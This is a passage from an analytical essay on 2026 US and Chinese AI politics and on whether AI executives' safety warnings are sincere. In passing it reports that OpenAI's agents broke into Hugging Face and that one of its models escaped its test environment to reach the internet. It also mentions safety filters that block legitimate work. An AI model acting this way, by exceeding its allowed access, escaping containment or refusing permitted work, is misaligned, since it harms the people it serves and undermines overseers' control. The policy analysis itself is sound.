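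Bessent also said China had ordered few H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. If so, the policy of keeping China dependent on American chips was failing because China was unwilling to buy many of them. Huang might answer that years of restrictions had taught Chinese companies not to rely on Nvidia. Bessent thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", and he still called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

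### Congress and the states

Members of Congress divide partly by which step of the race argument they believe. Republicans such as Ted Cruz and Jay Obernolte say America must stay ahead, though Obernolte has used the phrase to promote a bill with safety requirements. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, is harder to place because his inquiry into OpenAI doesn't depend on a view about superintelligence. He opened it in September over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Axios reported.

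Bernie Sanders accepts the claim that superintelligence is coming but draws the opposite conclusion to Cruz's. He argues that the United States and China should cooperate, because a system nobody controls would endanger people in both countries. After his panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The Trump administration later opened its own talks with Beijing, so the objection can hardly be to talking. Sanders still wants common limits on AI, while Trump wants to keep the US lead.

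In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

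The threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and outside estimates place even GPT-4, from 2023, above it. Companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, which might stop them from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw. The worry about China also applies much more strongly to this plan than to any state law. A pause of unknown length would stop American developers from training new frontier models while Chinese developers continued, unless Beijing agreed to something similar. Sanders's plan therefore depends on the cooperation he calls for.

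On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. A health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, he said, yet Congress was letting companies deploy a product that experts said might wipe out humanity "without even the most basic safeguards". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) adds that he will reintroduce his bill in January. (It also says that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, when the company had only postponed a training run.)

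Some other Democrats want less than a ban, or are less sure. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November to ask that the next majority leader have a "day-one plan" for regulating AI. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he supports outside evaluation of models, suggests a select committee on AI, and says he would "consider banning" recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would go further than the waiting period Amodei proposed eleven days later. Hickenlooper warns that a catastrophe could come soon, but he doesn't mention China. In the House, by contrast, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda on the first day.

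Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, appealed to the national interest to argue for regulation. At a hearing on 3 December, described in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she questioned Huang about the affair that might have helped powerful chips reach China. She said his conduct showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to "pass laws to protect our nation". Huang's behaviour is a good reason to enforce the chip controls, but it has little bearing on whether AI developers should have to test their models.

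From January, Democrats will control both houses. Two days after the election, they had at least 252 of the 435 House seats, with 25 races uncalled, according to an early count in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. They will be able to choose which bills get a hearing, and to order company heads to testify and hand over documents, without any Republican votes. Passing a law will still be much harder because of the filibuster and Trump's veto.

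Lawmakers also haven't agreed on what the law should say. Proposals include federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Congress also hasn't decided whether federal law should override state AI laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. He lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. A compromise limited to those aims would not address the dangers that Amodei and Altman have warned about.

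An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing ways to slow it down.

States have kept regulating AI despite Trump's order against their laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and by July Illinois had a frontier safety law too. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state laws had made her more hopeful about a federal one because they put pressure on Congress to act. The industry's complaints about a patchwork of laws may add to that pressure. A company that can't stop states from legislating has more to gain from a federal law, even a strict one, if it replaces the state laws.

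### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei two days after his September essay. Asked about his claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance. He wanted all countries to develop AI openly for everyone's benefit. He objected to Amodei's reason for wanting a lead but didn't say whether China would consider slowing down.

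State media went much further. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, alleged that the slowdown calls had an "ulterior motive" of preserving the leading companies' hold on the market. Its reporters noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after the news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's data centres over ten years. They also approvingly quoted Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. The timing is relevant, but the contracts are weaker evidence than the article suggests. A company that wants every developer to slow down together still needs computers, and it would be foolish to give them up before its rivals had agreed to slow down.

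A second article in Global Times (2026) described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "silent AI Cold War" to contain China. It acknowledged that Trump had rejected the calls as a hoax, but quoted experts who saw both positions as part of the same American effort to hold China back. On that reasoning, any American policy would confirm the theory, whether it sped up AI development or slowed it down.

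Still, the charge of containment is partly right. Amodei supports chip controls and measures against copying American models, both of which are meant to hold China back. Pacing alone would help China, because it would give Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei also wants China to accept similar limits, which must look to Beijing like a request to stay in second place. Beijing might be more receptive to an offer that left China in a stronger position, but such an offer would give up some of the lead that he thinks democracies need.

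China has commercial interests in this argument too. Global Times reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and had overtaken American ones. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, and says that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Free models are useful to poorer countries that can't afford American ones, and they also win users for Chinese companies. The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would be hardest on models like these, which nobody can recall after release.

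## How researchers judge the speakers' motives and reliability

David Sacks and the Chinese newspaper Global Times agree on very little, but in September 2026 both said that the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown to protect their own position. Some people who study the companies think the leaders mean what they say. Others read the leaders' essays as advertising or lobbying, or as the words of people who would like to stop but don't dare to.

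| Reading | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | The leaders expect very powerful AI soon and think it may be dangerous | They drop the warning whenever it becomes inconvenient |
| Marketing | They talk up AI's power, including its dangers, to attract investors | Companies that could profit from such talk avoid it |
| Shaping the rules | They want rules that suit them or hold back their rivals | They ask for rules that would hurt them more than their rivals |
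| A trap | Each would slow down if the others did, but fears doing so alone | They stop alone for a long time, or keep going after the others have stopped |

Most of these explanations can be true together. A drug company that believes in its vaccine will also advertise it and lobby for a subsidy. The trap even requires some sincere fear, because a company that saw no danger in its models would have no reason to want to stop building them. Only the strongest version of the marketing charge, that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, contradicts sincere belief.

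### Two studies of the rhetoric

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. His method is critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that asks how the wording of a text, and what it leaves out, supports the position of its author. The essays appeared within weeks of each other in 2024. Altman's has about 1,000 words and sounds like a prophecy, while Amodei's is roughly ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

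1. *Self-exemption.* The writer disowns the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei says he is often put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness.
2. *Inevitability.* AI appears as the next stage of history, with no sign that particular companies and investors chose to build it. Altman reduces decades of competing research programmes to "deep learning worked".
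3. *Qualified acknowledgement.* The writer admits a risk and immediately gives a reason for optimism, so the admission changes nothing.
4. *Implicit indispensability.* Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

Barkett doesn't conclude that either man is lying. He writes that the gap between Amodei's modest preface and his enormous predictions is not evidence of bad faith. Rivals would normally want to sound different, so he infers that these two sound alike at least partly because they are in the same position, with huge sums at stake, close public scrutiny and few rules.

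Barkett's examples are convincing, particularly those of the first move, but his inference about the companies' position is much weaker. It depends on two essays of the same kind from the same autumn, with no third company for comparison, though he suggests that others study Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amodei also worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, so the two men may have learned to talk about AI in the same place. Barkett acknowledges that he has no data on readers, so he can't tell whether the essays persuaded anybody.

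The third move is hard to distinguish from honest caution. Barkett tests for it by asking whether a concession narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei lists five things that limit even a very intelligent AI, such as the slowness of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett calls this a real analytical effort, but thinks it mainly makes the predictions look calculated. He has a point, because Amodei guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years and then says he is open to 1,000. But a sincere enthusiast could easily have written the same passage.

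The leaders have also become less fatalistic since 2024. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman wrote in his company's essay of 30 November 2026 that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Landymore finds it absurd that the head of one of the biggest labs worries about speed as if someone else were responsible for it. The criticism is fair, but Altman did at least write as though somebody could choose not to build superintelligence.

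Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a harsher charge in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describing promises about AGI as "deep hype", so vast, distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them now. This keeps investors interested for much longer than ordinary product hype, which fades when the product disappoints. He finds nine kinds of uncertainty in a series of public statements and documents. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics.

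He writes that changes in the predicted arrival date of AGI often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. Companies can present AGI as near when they want money and light regulation, and as distant when someone asks for results.

He shows fairly well that the claims are vague and sometimes contradict each other. OpenAI says its mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, but he cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved when it could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Altman has promised that AGI will bring abundance, but has also said that it could be built and the world would go on in mostly the same way.

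He infers the connection between predicted dates and funding but doesn't test it. He lists half a dozen predictions and mentions some large investments, such as Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, but never compares their timing. A proper test would collect every dated forecast by a company head and check whether the predicted dates moved closer more often before funding rounds than at other times.

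Amodei would be hard to explain with the theory that shifting dates raises money, since his predicted dates barely changed between October 2024 and January 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion in mid-2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and at $380 billion by February 2026. Perhaps investors respond just as well to a steady date in the near future, but then the shifting isn't what raises the money.

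Belsunces Gonçalves also counts both promises and warnings as hype, because promises attract investment and warnings make the speakers look responsible. Almost nothing a company head could say about AGI would therefore count against his theory. He wrote before 2026, when several leaders cited short timelines to call for binding rules, so the connection he draws between short timelines and light regulation needs revising. He also wrongly places the open letter calling for a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. The letter came out on 22 March, nearly eight weeks before the testimony.

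### Who gave the warning first, and who never gave it

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee it was "demonstrably false" that the talk of human extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said these concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He is right about the history. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and worried about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

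This shows that the companies didn't invent the danger. It doesn't show that their leaders believe in it, because a company can use an old fear to sell a new product. Krueger told the committee that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, that they want to make a great deal of money, and that they think someone else will build the technology if they don't. He also thinks they are desperate, because they are a few years from building something that scares them and don't believe anyone can stop the race. His account combines sincere belief, marketing and competitive pressure, and sounds more realistic than any one of these explanations alone.

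The leaders' records are better evidence of their motives than the age of the idea. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei traces his work on AI risks to 2016, when he co-wrote a paper on the subject, about five years before Anthropic existed. Both men already had careers in technology, but neither was selling a chatbot at the time.

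Altman has been less consistent since then. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, in 2025 he opposed compulsory vetting of models, and in 2026 he asked for limits on superintelligence. This could be opportunism, but the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents also gave him a good reason to change his mind. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that he wanted to speak more forcefully as AI became more powerful. Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly tripled from March to July that year, so he had a stronger reason to warn people and also a bigger business to promote.

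The richest sellers of AI mostly don't talk about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that such talk sells AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that a general AI overlord was not something to worry about, and Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Their companies have all made a lot of money from AI. At most, frightening claims may help companies that depend on investors' belief in a huge future. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google DeepMind, whose head has also warned of the danger.

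Analysts at PitchBook, which sells data on private investments, see commercial motives behind the companies' appeals for safety. An opinion column in Mint quotes them as calling these appeals "tactical market strategies", and adds that dramatic hints of power support high valuations. The analysts also argue that audits and slower development could keep out open-weight start-ups that can't afford to comply. That is a sound argument about the effect of the rules, but it doesn't establish the companies' motives.

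Anthropic's share prospectus should be a good place to check whether the company uses fear of AI as a sales pitch, since it was written for investors. The prospectus has 93 pages of risks and warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, listed its risks in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company.

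Neither impression reveals much about what Anthropic's leaders believe. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A company would therefore include the warning even if its chief executive thought it was nonsense. Still, a careful reader found little fear, which would be odd if fear sold the shares.

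### The fear of stopping alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. It removed that promise in February 2026. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told TIME that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan was describing competitive pressure on his own company, but removing the promise was also convenient, because Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month. The blogger behind TechTrenches, who is very critical of the company, says he can't show that one caused the other.

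The trap doesn't explain every broken promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case. In the same 2023 policy, Anthropic had said it would define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, having published only broad thresholds for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Competition is unlikely to have kept the company from finishing a definition, so ordinary slippage seems a better explanation.

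Anthropic's prospectus is a better example of the trap. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company tells investors that it will admit outside evaluators but that any slowdown beyond this has to cover the whole industry. It also describes "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of the same process. Both positions make sense for a company that intends to move as fast as the rules allow and wants stricter rules, but also for one that expects to win under those stricter rules.

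Anthropic is also partly responsible for the race it says it can't leave. In his second essay, Amodei says that his strategy of setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top", works better for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

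### Those who think the leaders exaggerate

A leader can be sincere and still be wrong about how close superintelligence is. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has long argued that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a different design. He has also accused the heads of rival labs of spreading fear to get rules against open models. LeCun has his own interests, since he spent years at Meta, which released open models, then left to start a company based on his alternative design.

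The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified alongside Altman in May 2023. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes him as telling senators that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence, despite all of the media hype". Marcus thinks AI needs explicit rules and symbols as well as neural networks. Like Altman, he asked for regulation. He argued that existing systems were already doing harm, which is a reason for regulation that doesn't depend on AGI being near.

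LeCun and Marcus are making claims about methods, and progress since then has not settled whether they are right. The strongest systems of 2026 don't just predict text but also learn by trial and error, use tools and keep notes. Their success could mean that LeCun and Marcus were wrong, or that the companies have quietly added some of what the two men said was missing. Progress has cast more doubt on the comforting conclusion many people drew from these claims, that there was plenty of time, than on the claims themselves.

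The sceptics' argument does weaken one point in the leaders' favour, their sincerity. People who doubt that AGI is coming rarely found companies to build it, and investors rarely fund the few who do. The heads of these companies would therefore be unusually confident about AGI whether or not the evidence justified it, so their sincerity, even if complete, adds very little to the case that they are right.

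### Those who think the leaders understate the danger

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, accepts that Amodei is worried but criticises him for doing too little about it. He had compared the industry to a car going at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, Häggström concluded that Amodei was proposing a much smaller slowdown, and changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

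Häggström objects to the 14 days for which Anthropic will keep a new frontier model out of work on its successors. If full recursive self-improvement began and people lost control after six more generations of Claude, the six waits would add up to 84 days. He calls this optimistic because there might be fewer generations and work could continue during the waits. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add up to 360 to 540 days.

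Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do too. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He supports a position called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it in reply.

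Häggström's calculation leaves out Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, and OpenAI is only a month behind, the world gains at most about a month. The same is true if Anthropic quits altogether, so the case for stopping alone depends mostly on whether doing so would persuade governments. A leading developer that shut down its research because it thought the work too dangerous might persuade them in a way that another essay would not, but nobody knows, since no leading developer has tried.

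Much of the disagreement is about how large the danger is. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. On that view, Anthropic has no duty to stop. In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds this view or why he is confident that he would notice if it stopped being true.

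In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but none of the heads of the leading American AI developers.

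Most of the people who signed the statement had no AI to sell, and some wanted to ban the product, which weakens the theory that warnings about superintelligence are marketing. The institute does have a link to the industry, because Elon Musk has given it a lot of money. OpenAI has made a declaration that sounds similar to the statement, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. But the prohibition would stop anyone from building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic propose to keep going until they themselves conclude that it isn't.

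### Four tests for an outsider

Outsiders can't observe company leaders' motives directly, but they can check whether a leader gave a warning before standing to gain from it, repeats it in private, lost something by giving it, and asks for something against the company's interest. None of these tests is conclusive, and recent cases show how each can mislead.

One test of sincerity is whether a speaker held a belief before they could profit from it. Altman and Amodei both pass, at least for their belief that superintelligence is dangerous. But a belief someone held in 2015 can later become a sales pitch and still be sincere.

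Anthropic proposed weaker regulation in private than it had supported in public, as its draft bill showed when it leaked in October 2026. Amodei had argued publicly that June for a government power to block unsafe models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could have done so only over an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reports. Critics said these included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed.

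Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some ideas were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft needn't describe an ideal law but thinks it's a bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a starting point. In November, after the leak, Amodei said federal law should mostly leave states free to go further. That might be an honest correction or a response to being caught.

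In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because "everything happening with safety" made it a bad time. This may be less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, as Hindustan Times notes.

Amodei has a stronger claim. When Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, listed ways in which Anthropic was behaving like any other company, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power, Amodei replied with a list of things it had given up. He wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, and probably lost much of its lead of several months. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that competitors use this as a selling point. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these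 choices were expensive and sees no nefarious scheme behind them, but thinks circumstances left the company little choice in several cases.

Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. This didn't go against his interests, because he had incorporated xAI that same month and had no such model, so a pause would have held back OpenAI while his own company caught up. He had also warned about AI for years, so he may well have meant it, but the request doesn't show whether he did.

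### The two pauses

| Test | OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Anthropic's delay, November 2026 to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before it paid? | Altman warned in 2015, but opposed mandatory vetting in 2025 | Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016 |
| In private? | No private record is public | Anthropic told investors first, in different words |
| At a cost? | Yes, by its own account, but it gives no figure | Probably, though the shares rose on the day |
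| Against interest? | Partly, but it had an urgent problem to fix | Partly, but it was also protecting its own property |

OpenAI paused after one of its models got out of its test environment and reached the internet. It didn't wait for its rivals to pause too, which counts against the idea that competition traps companies so that none can ever stop alone. But almost any company would have stopped at that point. Leaders who sincerely worried about the danger would want to know what had happened, and so would the company's lawyers, especially with a Senate inquiry into the summer's break-ins already open. A pause that wasn't prompted by an accident would be much better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe.

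Anthropic's delay in training its next model looks like such a case, because Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. But he announced it on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares in an offering that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported, so it did not hide the delay until it had investors' money. False statements in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so even TechTrenches believes that something was postponed. But nobody outside the company can check the original start date or how much of the delay was due to safety.

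Anthropic described the delay differently to its two audiences. It told investors that it needed to protect its models and intellectual property from theft, and listed the lost time as a risk to revenue. In November Amodei also cited the quality of the model's alignment and spoke of holding the company to a higher standard of safety. Both accounts can be true. A stolen model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and losing it would also be very expensive, so a company that cared only about money might have delayed training to prevent theft.

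Anthropic's share price is also weak evidence of Amodei's motives. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of his essay, but according to TechTrenches, the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy them whatever he wrote. The rise may not mean that investors rewarded his show of caution.

TechTrenches also lists years of warnings by AI companies and finds that every one in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The list is accurate enough to embarrass the companies, but Anthropic has so many of these events that an essay published on a random day would probably fall close to one. Between 28 May and 30 November it announced a funding round, filed twice for its stock market listing, released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and began trading. More than half the days in that period were within two weeks of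 one of those events, even without counting its other releases.

January should provide a better test, because Amodei has left room for a longer delay. If a rival releases a clearly better model over the winter and Anthropic still holds off on training, it will be accepting a competitive disadvantage that is hard to explain as marketing, and doing what the trap is supposed to prevent. If Anthropic starts training on time, outsiders will learn very little, because they won't be able to tell whether it finished the work or gave in to competitive pressure.
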